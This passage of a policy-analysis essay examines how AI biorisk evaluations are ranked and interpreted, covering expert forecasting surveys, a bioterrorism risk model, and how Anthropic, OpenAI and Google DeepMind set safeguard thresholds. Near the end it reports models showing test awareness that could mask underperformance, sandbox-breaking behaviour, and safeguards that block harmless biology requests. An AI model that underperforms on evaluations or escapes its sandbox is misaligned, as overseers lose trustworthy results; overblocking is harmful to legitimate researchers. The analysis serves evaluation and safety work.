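|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| A regional outbreak | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 60% | 3 |
| A local attack | 100 | 1 in 50 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |

The pandemic ranks first by consequence, last by likelihood and first by expected deaths. But the test for the regional outbreak would prevent the most deaths, because it is much better at detecting the danger.

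The result depends on a probability that nobody knows, as it did in the earlier comparison of chemical attacks with pandemics. If the chance of a pandemic were 1 in 100,000, the pandemic test would prevent ten expected deaths a year and easily rank first. A ranking by expected harm can therefore depend on a guess, even if it looks more objective than a ranking by consequence.

Evaluators still need to consider likelihood, because if they looked only at the size of the harm, they could spend all their resources on nearly impossible scenarios. But when several capabilities have similarly uncertain probabilities, it makes sense to start with the one that could do the most damage. The argument is stronger for pandemics because they are hard to stop. Governments and developers could learn from a local attack and improve their safeguards, but the lessons of a pandemic might come too late for millions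 of people.

Experts can reduce some of the guesswork by forecasting how much a particular test result should change the estimated risk. These forecasts are more useful to an evaluator than opinions about how worrying biological weapons are in general.

### Tractability and neglect

A ranking by tractability favours tests that researchers can build quickly and score reliably. This is appealing because a test is only useful if someone can run it. Pannu and colleagues share part of this concern, because they want evaluators to turn broad capabilities into concrete measurements. Otherwise, the results may depend too much on who judges them.

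The easiest skills to test aren't necessarily the ones that matter. If funders reward measurable progress within two years, they may get even more evaluations made up of written biology questions.

The IAPS survey shows how much the time limit and budget can affect a ranking. Controlling who can access an AI model's internal parameters scored 4.75 for importance, slightly above CBRN evaluations, but only 2.75 for tractability, and came 44th overall. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting more than two years for such areas. Similarly, if a difficult CBRN test addresses a serious danger, a low tractability score may be a reason to give it more time and money.

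The value of a new test also depends on the tests others have already built. Suppose existing tests would detect 80% of models that could help cause a pandemic, and a new test would raise this to 82%. If such models would cause an expected ten deaths a year without any testing, the new test would prevent 0.2 deaths a year. In a domain with no tests, the expected toll might be only one death a year. But a first test that detected half of the dangerous models there would prevent 0.5 deaths a year, so it would be the better choice despite the smaller risk.

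Neither the Delphi experts nor the IAPS respondents rated how neglected each item was. The IAPS question about tractability came close because it asked about additional money, but it didn't require respondents to estimate how much others were already spending. This is a serious omission for anyone choosing between the four domains, because testing is concentrated on biology.

Areas within biology can also be neglected. In 2024, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessments of AI models built specifically for biology. Only two of the 12 developers they compared, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a detailed approach to testing biological risks. RAND has since tested whether general-purpose agents can operate specialised biological tools, but such tests don't replace assessments of the tools' own capabilities.

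Neglect alone isn't enough reason to fund a test either. Other researchers may have avoided an area because the danger is small or because nobody knows how to measure it. Some tests may also add little because the skills they measure tend to improve together, and Pannu and colleagues expect some such correlation between dangerous capabilities. If one test already predicts the results of three others, evaluators could spend the money on testing something less closely related.

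Consequence is a good basis for deciding which harms to consider first, but the other factors should also affect which tests evaluators build. For example, Anterola and colleagues found no specific indicator for the delivery stage of a biological attack. An attack can't cause mass casualties without delivery, so ranking by consequence would favour filling that gap, as would ranking by neglect. Ranking by tractability might not, because evaluators would have to find a way to measure the skill without creating a guide for attackers.

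## Expert forecasts of what an evaluation result would mean

A developer choosing between tests can ask experts how likely an attack would be if a model passed each test, rather than which risks worry them most. The answers are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else has happened. Suppose experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, and would raise it to 0.9% if a model passed one test but only to 0.35% if it passed another. The developer would learn more from the first test, provided a pass is about equally likely on both.

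A forecaster's estimates have to fit together. The overall estimate is an average of the estimates after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(epidemic) = P(epidemic | pass) × P(pass) + P(epidemic | fail) × P(fail)

If a forecaster puts the overall risk at 0.3%, the chance of a pass at 20% and the risk after a pass at 0.9%, their estimate of the risk after a fail must be 0.15%. So a forecaster who would raise their estimate sharply after a pass should also lower it somewhat after a fail, unless they thought a pass was very unlikely.

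### A survey of epidemic risk

The largest exercise of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, 27 of whom had experience in both, and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions). Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which AI models had gained a particular capability, and for some combinations of safeguards.

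| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar, whereas in an earlier tournament superforecasters mostly gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than specialists did, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*.

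The study's best-known finding is the fivefold rise for the VCT, a test of practical virology troubleshooting, but some other capabilities produced increases of about the same size. The study is therefore more useful as evidence that experts take such tests seriously than as a guide to which test matters most.

The figures also imply that the experts thought an early pass was unlikely. If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk after a pass is 1.5%, the chance of a pass can't be more than 20%, because a 20% chance would account for the whole 0.3% even if a fail meant no risk at all. (The medians of a group don't have to obey this rule exactly, but each person's forecasts should.)

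Most survey participants didn't expect a model to match the top virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then compared OpenAI's o3 with five teams of virologists and found that, as of April 2025, it already matched the best team. The researchers thought models had probably also reached a second capability from the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

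A later survey suggests that the experts' estimate for 2028 did not rise to 1.5% after the o3 result. Some months after the result came out, the same institute asked 77 people a nearly identical question about 2028, and their median answer was again 0.3%. The later panel had different members, and some of them may not have known about o3. But the later question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and this should have pushed the estimates up.

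One explanation is that people who see a model pass a test early often decide that the test was easier than they had thought. The experts may have imagined that a model matching the best virologists could also do much else. The model that passed was o3, which they could try for themselves. A conditional forecast can therefore overstate how much a result will change people's minds.

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% depends on safeguards that include protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals, and a requirement that frontier models be closed. Governments haven't adopted that requirement, and capable open-weight models are already available, so the 0.4% estimate doesn't describe the present situation.

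### Whether the two scenarios are comparable

It seems odd that a good score on a troubleshooting test would raise the risk to 1.5%, while half of non-experts being able to make influenza would raise it only to 1.25%. The second scenario is much closer to an actual attack because it includes success in the laboratory.

The two questions differ in timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the same study, dates the test results to the first quarter of 2026. A pass then would leave about two more years for models to improve before 2028. The influenza scenario has no specific date, so forecasters could have imagined it happening at any time up to 2028. For them, the early pass is evidence that AI is progressing quickly, which the influenza scenario may not be.

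The two medians also differ by only a quarter of a percentage point, which could easily be chance with 46 experts whose individual estimates probably varied a great deal. This gap is not good evidence that the VCT is a better warning sign than a laboratory trial in which half of the novices succeeded.

### What the test itself contributes

Timing is only part of the problem, because a model that passes a virology test has usually improved at many other things, including planning, coding and reading scientific papers. Experts who hear about the pass will raise their risk estimates for all of these reasons, so the increase doesn't measure how much danger comes from virology troubleshooting.

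An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progresses quickly, in which case the yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.2%, and a 90% chance that it progresses slowly, in which case the risk is 0.2%. The overall risk is then 0.3%. Suppose also that a model has a 90% chance of passing some test if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow, and that the tested skill is useless to an attacker.

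P(fast | pass) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 67%

After a pass, the estimated risk nearly triples to about 0.87% (0.67 × 1.2% + 0.33 × 0.2%), even though the skill itself does not increase the risk.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer who only wants a warning can use any test that gives one when models become dangerous. But a developer who responds by removing the model's knowledge of virology might expect the risk to fall from 1.5% back to 0.3%, and it wouldn't fall that far if most of the rise came from the model's other abilities.

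Overlap between tests is also a problem for anyone using the forecasts to rank tests. If ten tests all track general progress, a pass on each will appear to change the risk a lot when experts consider it alone, even if nine of the tests add almost no information beyond the first. It would be more useful to ask experts how they would estimate the risk if a model passed one test and failed another, or how much a pass would matter if they already knew the model's general ability. That requires many more questions, and 13 capabilities that a model either has or lacks can combine in 8,192 ways.

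### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

Researchers can check a forecast of an experiment, unlike a forecast of a rare epidemic. Before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts.

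| Group | People | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated the novices' success rates, especially for novices with models. The trial's designers had expected even higher rates. But the trial was small, so its results are uncertain. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, so the median forecast of 12% for the internet group may not have been wrong. The forecast of 27% for the group with models is well outside the plausible range.

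The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, which fits a common finding that specialists aren't always good at predicting outcomes in their own field. But the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. The comparison closest to statistical significance was between the virologists' forecasts for people with models and everyone else's (P = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues compared the superforecasters with all the experts, the P values were 0.24 for forecasts about people with models and 0.73 for forecasts about people without them.

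Those tests compare averages, which a few extreme answers can distort, so they may miss a real difference between typical group members. The researchers also drew repeated random samples from their data, and the three groups came out in the same order in more than 75% of them. They call this order robust, which seems too strong when up to a quarter of the samples gave a different one.

The virologists also look better if we ask how much they expected models to help. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double it. Measured in percentage points, the two groups expected about the same gain, 10 points and 8. The virologists' main error was to overestimate how many novices could do the work at all. People who have done something for years may forget how hard it was to learn. (The median of each column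 doesn't tell us exactly what gain the typical person expected, so this comparison is rough.)

### What the trial did to the estimates of risk

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately included ten superforecasters and no virologists. Their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

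These changes are small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The range was much narrower in the second survey. Evidence may have brought the forecasters together, but they had also seen one another's answers, and people may move towards the middle of a group without learning anything.

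Parry and colleagues also asked what people would conclude from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the novices with models and 5% of those without succeeded, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%.

The last figure is close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel, which had different members, gave for a world in which half of non-experts could synthesise influenza. The tasks differ, but most of the later forecasters thought that success at one would go with success at the other. The forecast based on the VCT has held up less well than these two, which is a reason to prefer forecasts based on what people achieve in a laboratory.

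A fivefold gain in novices' success would only about double the estimated risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%. One reason is that the estimate covers all human-caused outbreaks, including accidents such as laboratory leaks. If accidents that AI doesn't affect made up 0.1 percentage points of the original risk, the risk of a deliberate attack would have tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Another reason is that an attacker would still face most of the other problems.

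The forecasters don't expect such a result soon. After seeing the first trial, their median forecast for the success rate with models was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%. That range is narrow, and the result of a second trial of the same size could easily fall outside it by chance, even if the models hadn't changed. The forecasters may have relied too heavily on the 5.2% they had just seen.

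### Errors in opposite directions

Forecasters in the first study underestimated models' test scores. They expected models to need at least five more years to match the best virologists on a test that a model had passed by the time the study appeared. In the second study, forecasters overestimated how much models would help people, expecting novices with models to succeed about five times as often as they did.

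These errors don't cancel out, because someone who makes both expects good test scores to be far off but dangerous when they arrive. The evidence from 2025 suggests that models scored well early but gave less practical help than expected. If so, the link between a high VCT score and an epidemic is weaker than the experts assumed, and 1.5% was too high an estimate of the risk based on o3's result alone.

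This argument has two limitations. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the same people did not necessarily make both errors. The comparison between laboratory results and forecasts also depends on one trial with older models. The next laboratory trial could surprise forecasters in the same way that the pace of AI progress on benchmarks already has.

### From a capability to expected deaths

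*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the estimated risk of an epidemic into six parts that readers can dispute separately. A single estimate hides the reasoning, because a forecaster who says 1.5% might think that many people would try to cause one and few would succeed, or the reverse. The report covers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000.

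Expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the education and money to make an attempt. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it did.

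Righetti estimated each part from past cases, comparisons with other activities, interviews and the survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters described above. He then asked what would change if AI systems passed two thresholds. The first is passed if a laboratory trial finds that models raise by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. The second is passed if models help graduates write an attack plan that a panel of national security judges considers satisfactory. Arrows in the table show the values that change.

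| Part of the model | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people able to attempt it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: success outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

(Righetti's tables label O as the share of people who would be stopped, but his totals work only if it is the share who succeed.)

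In his simulations, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. With 2.5 million deaths as the central figure for an epidemic, expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. At $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths come to roughly $100 billion. Both yearly death tolls are midpoints of very wide ranges, and the range for the 14,000 figure runs from about 1,000 to 305,000. The average across the simulations would be higher than the midpoint because a few end in enormous losses.

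The web page summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. In the full report, those figures are the median estimates of 11 reviewers, and Righetti's own estimates are higher.

### The assumptions that drive the result

Only one of the changes in the table comes directly from the trial result that defines the first threshold. The others are Righetti's judgements about what else would be true if models were that capable. Multiplying the values in the table while adding one change at a time shows how much each change contributes.

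| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Graduates become twice as likely to try | 0.82% |
| Others become ten times as able and twice as likely to try | 1.0% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 1.1% |

The measured capability accounts for about a third of the increase. Much of the rest comes from the assumption that more people would try if they knew AI could help. That is plausible, but no capability evaluation could detect such a change. If nobody became more willing to try, the final figure would be about 0.7%.

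The share of people who would try is also among the least certain inputs. Righetti rates the evidence for it as low and notes that governments may have better data. The model multiplies its inputs, so if the true rates were a tenth of his estimates, the chance of an epidemic would also be a tenth as large, whatever the evaluations showed.

In the calculation, about three quarters of the baseline risk comes from the 150,000 people with PhDs, while in the AI scenario about 60% comes from science graduates. This shift supports the concern about novices, but it depends on the scenario's assumption that models help graduates far more than they help PhDs.

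The second threshold, for attack plans, has no visible effect on the numbers. Righetti reasons that people who succeed in the laboratory today must be unusually capable, so they would also be good at everything else. If AI models let less capable people succeed in the laboratory, the average success rate outside it would fall, and he assumes that AI help with planning roughly makes up for this. The argument is reasonable, but it means developers can't use his model to estimate how much a planning test is worth on its own.

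Righetti also estimates that the number of people still willing to continue halves each time the required effort doubles. He expects about 85% of graduates' successes without AI to come from people who keep going for at least six months. To raise the overall success rate much, a model would have to help people who would otherwise give up sooner. A three-month trial is a sensible test of that, whereas a year-long trial might mostly measure what persistent people can already do.

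A third capability shows that tests can rank differently by the chance of an epidemic than by expected deaths. If models could also help identify viruses capable of causing a pandemic, Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because the epidemics would be worse. A test for this capability would therefore rank first by expected deaths but low by the chance of an epidemic.

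### How far the reviewers confirm the model

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in spring 2025 and were advised to spend about five hours on it. They entered their own values, then gave a final estimate that could differ from the model's. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, somewhat less than Righetti's.

The similarity is only modest support because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and estimates, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. He acknowledges this and presents the review as a complement to the larger survey, whose participants hadn't seen his figures. But that survey also supplied some of the model's inputs, so it isn't an independent check either. At least two of the six specialists, Gary Ackerman and Rocco Casagrande, have helped build AI biology tests.

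The medians also don't show how much the experts disagreed. For several inputs, one reviewer's whole range of plausible values lay above another's. Survey answers about whether a suitable virus design already exists fell into two clusters, one high and one low, so the median may describe almost nobody's view. Righetti gave that part of the survey little weight and relied more on private conversations with experts, which readers can't check.

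The reviewers' typical range widens with each step, from a factor of about ten for the number of people able to attempt an attack, to about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and about a thousand for deaths. Better capability tests could narrow the estimate of laboratory success, but the final range would stay wide because the other inputs would be just as uncertain.

### What a test is worth

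A large update isn't enough to make a test valuable, because the result that causes it may be very unlikely. A simple measure multiplies the two:

Value of the information ≈ P(pass) × (risk after a pass − current risk)

Ranking tests by the expected rise in the estimate after a pass gives the same order as ranking them by both that rise and the expected fall after a fail. The expected rise and fall are always equal, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one.

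The next table compares three tests when the current risk is 0.3%. Forecasters gave the estimate of 0.7% for a fivefold gain in the laboratory, and the other figures are invented.

| Test | Chance of a pass | Risk after a pass | Rise | Chance × rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another written virology test | 95% | 0.31% | 0.01 points | 0.0095 |
| Laboratory trial of separate tasks | 5% | 0.7% | 0.4 points | 0.020 |
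| Laboratory trial of a whole process | 1% | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 0.012 |

The written test ranks last because everyone expects the model to pass. The trial of a whole process could change experts' views the most, but it probably won't. The trial of separate tasks is narrowly the best choice here. If the chance of a pass were 2% instead of 5%, it would fall to last place.

Those chances are also forecasts, and the experts who predicted that the VCT result would come after 2030 were badly wrong about one of them. When they made that prediction, they would have considered the VCT a very informative test, because they thought a pass was unlikely and would have been alarmed by one.

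Information is also worth more if it could change a decision. Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and safeguards costing $2 billion a year would halve the risk of one. At the current risk of 0.3%, the safeguards would save an expected $1.5 billion, so they aren't worth buying. At 0.7%, they would save an expected $3.5 billion, a net gain of $1.5 billion. A 5% chance of learning that the risk is 0.7% is therefore worth $75 million. By the same method, the trial of a whole process is worth $55 million.

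The written test has no value in this example, because the safeguards would not be worth buying whether the result was a pass or a fail. It could be worth running if the developer had already bought the safeguards and a fail might justify dropping them. A trial that ends after the decision also has no value for that decision, however large its update would have been.

### Panels simulated by language models

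A Delphi study with human experts usually takes three or four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). By then a developer may have released another model. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models. Each of five simulated panellists received a different professional background and gave an estimate with reasons. Another model summarised the answers anonymously, and the panellists then revised their own.

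To check the estimates, the researchers hid known results from three cybersecurity benchmarks and had simulated panels predict them in a single round. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the typical error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. The predictions became much worse when the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, which shows that the panels relied on prior information about the systems.

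The panels judged their own uncertainty less well. The ranges panellists considered plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat these ranges as confidence intervals.

They also used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on sea-level rise. In one of the cybersecurity studies, the experts had estimated an attacker's chance of success given the hardest task a model could solve, which is the same kind of conditional forecast as those about the VCT. The simulated panels agreed with the human experts on most questions. They disagreed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. Epidemic forecasts have much in common with those questions.

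None of this work tested CBRN risks. Agreement with human experts is also a doubtful standard where the experts have been wrong. A model trained on the virology literature may reproduce virologists' mistaken beliefs about what novices can do. Five simulated panellists based on one model may also repeat its errors, even if they are given different professional backgrounds.

Simulated panels may be most useful for finding out what an estimate depends on. A simulated panel can answer the same question hundreds of times with different evidence, including more combinations of test results than a human panel would be willing to work through. This could help show whether passing a virology test still affects the estimate once the panel knows how capable the model is in general. A good first check in biology would be to have a simulated panel predict the results of the next laboratory trial before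 they come out, as the human forecasters did for Active Site.

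## How results and expert judgement shape developers' decisions

A developer usually has only days or weeks to decide what safeguards a new model needs, so it starts with the quickest tests. Comparing the model with an older one on automated benchmarks takes days, according to the Frontier Model Forum. For a model close to a threshold, testing for bottlenecks can take up to a couple of weeks because specialists have to question the model and review the results. Simulating a large part of an attack takes so many resources that the Forum suggests doing it periodically, to learn about AI models in general, instead of for every release.

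Studies with people also vary greatly in the effort they require. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to write an attack plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). In a newer exercise, 32 participants worked on two scenarios for up to 16 hours, according to the system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

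| Study | People | Time for each person | Total participant time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planning trial, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Up to 2 days | Up to 20 working days per group |
| Anthropic's expert exercise, Claude Mythos 5.2 | 32 | Up to 16 hours | Up to 64 working days |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | 153 | 39 four-hour sessions | About 3,000 working days |

The totals assume eight-hour days and full attendance, and they leave out graders and organisers.

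A developer can skip the expensive studies with little harm if benchmarks are enough to show that a model isn't dangerous. Benchmarks can't show this for the strongest models, so the developer has to run studies with people or assume that the model is dangerous. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no uplift trial for the other six developers it compared, although OpenAI and Meta had reported controlled studies the year before. MCNAIR points out that Anthropic's assessment of novel weapons depends on labour-intensive evaluations. These will be hard to sustain when releases are only three weeks apart, as two of Anthropic's were in September 2026.

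The Forum describes an arrangement in which the people who test the model report to a separate decision-maker, who weighs the results, can stop a release and is accountable for the remaining risk. Stelling and colleagues studied twelve published safety frameworks and found it unclear who has the final say. The frameworks' median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%.

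### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time. These include classifiers that block dangerous conversations about biology and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two main reasons for the decision. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for CBRN work, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested.

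The planning trial's result was less clear. According to the online primer *Claude 4*, people with only the internet scored an average of 25% and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio was 2.53, below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable (and well below the fivefold level of concern that Epoch AI questioned). But with a baseline of 25%, a ratio of 2.8 means a score of 70%, which is within the Opus 4 result's margin of error, so the true ratio could easily have been over the limit. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out dangerous uplift.

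Other results suggested lower risk. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. The model also did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on short computational biology tasks and couldn't complete them consistently.

No single test therefore showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The red-teamers' impressions and the narrow margin in the trial persuaded Anthropic that it couldn't rule this out. But Anthropic had already chosen, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't established that they were necessary, partly to practise using them. The test results supported that plan more than they caused it. Clearly reassuring results might have led Anthropic to drop the protections later, which it said it was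 willing to do.

Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 and hadn't publicly done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the levels now referred to sets of safeguards. It had published the capability threshold for ASL-4 in March, so outsiders knew which ability it claimed to have ruled out, but not what protections would have followed if it hadn't ruled that ability out.

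### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out long tasks for a user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's indicators are all biology tests, so the chemical part of the rating came from the company's rules rather than evidence about chemistry.

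Google DeepMind sets a warning level below its threshold, and reaching that level calls for closer testing and preparation. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the warning level for CBRN. In its November 2025 assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. It found the model's answers accurate and occasionally useful in practice, but generally not complete or novel enough to give low- to medium-resourced attackers significant help. Judging whether an answer is complete enough takes a specialist, so expert opinion decided this case too, but here it supported the conclusion that the model was below the threshold.

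### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The developer therefore has to show that a model is safe before leaving out the protections, but can add them without first showing that the model is dangerous.

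Whether this is sensible depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let P be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of a miss (leaving a dangerous model unprotected) and F the cost of a false alarm (protecting a harmless one). If the safeguards work, the developer should apply them when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, which is the same as

P > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability that a model is dangerous is above 5%. Suppose the tests leave a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A developer that acts only when danger is more likely than not would release the model unprotected, which makes sense only if the two mistakes are about equally bad. The Frontier Model Forum favours caution, noting that developers may test too many models in depth because missing a harmful capability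 is worse than running an extra test.

The rule is incomplete until the developer says how small the probability must be for the danger to count as ruled out. A company that sets the limit at 1% and one that sets it at 20% could both say they follow the rule, yet reach opposite decisions about the same model.

The rule also stops being informative once every new model passes the rule-out tests, because it then always requires the safeguards. That seems to have happened with Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which the company now calls CB-1. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was treating both its larger models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. The harder decisions now concern CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

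### Anthropic's 2026 findings

Anthropic had changed its approach before it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an online summary of that assessment, describes a policy, adopted in February 2026, that relies less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk. The model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, because it could give specific advice that might save even experts time. It had also saturated many of the tests.

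In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved users. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2, and introduced protections against both dangers anyway, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*. The article argues that the difficulty of measuring CB-2 biases decisions towards "not crossed", because weak tests can easily fail to produce the strong evidence that the threshold requires. It recommends intermediate warning levels similar to Google DeepMind's.

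Anthropic reached the same conclusion about two models in September. It held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to the model's system card. Three weeks later, it found that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier model's ability to replace scarce experts, which Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic therefore decided the second case largely by comparison with the first, which is quick but repeats any mistake in the earlier judgement.

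The November assessment of Mythos 5.2 has the fullest evidence, some of which suggests that the model helps substantially. In the expert exercise, 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. By that estimate, if 16 hours is two working days, the model made people about 7.5 times as fast.

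The model saved time, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. It cited research that was only superficially relevant, and it exaggerated the novelty of small changes to existing work. An attacker trying to make something new would need good judgement about both relevance and novelty, so it is reasonable to give these failures more weight than the time saved. Still, the time saved and the feasibility scores both come from graders' opinions, and experts used their own judgement in deciding that the failures were serious enough to keep the model below CB-2.

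thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed it. This is a fair criticism. If the next model's best report scores 5 for feasibility, nobody outside the company can tell whether that should count as crossing the threshold. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden advance, such as somebody finding a way around the model's usual mistakes.

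The wording of the threshold also mattered, and Anthropic had changed it from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company believes its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. But a model that significantly helps a skilled team without replacing its specialists could have crossed the old threshold and doesn't cross the new one.

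The low feasibility scores from the expert exercise would also be less reassuring if a model had performed below its ability. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

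A wrong judgement about CB-2 would probably matter less for Fable than for Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards for all users, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The screening of those organisations therefore has to guard against any danger the capability tests might have missed.

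### What false alarms cost

Fable's precautions also affect ordinary users. At launch, the safeguards for all topics combined were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The company had tuned them conservatively so that it could release the model quickly.

Two months later, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 blocked requests at the same rate as Fable 5 after the August cut, Fable 5.2 would block about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 originally did (0.15 × 0.60).

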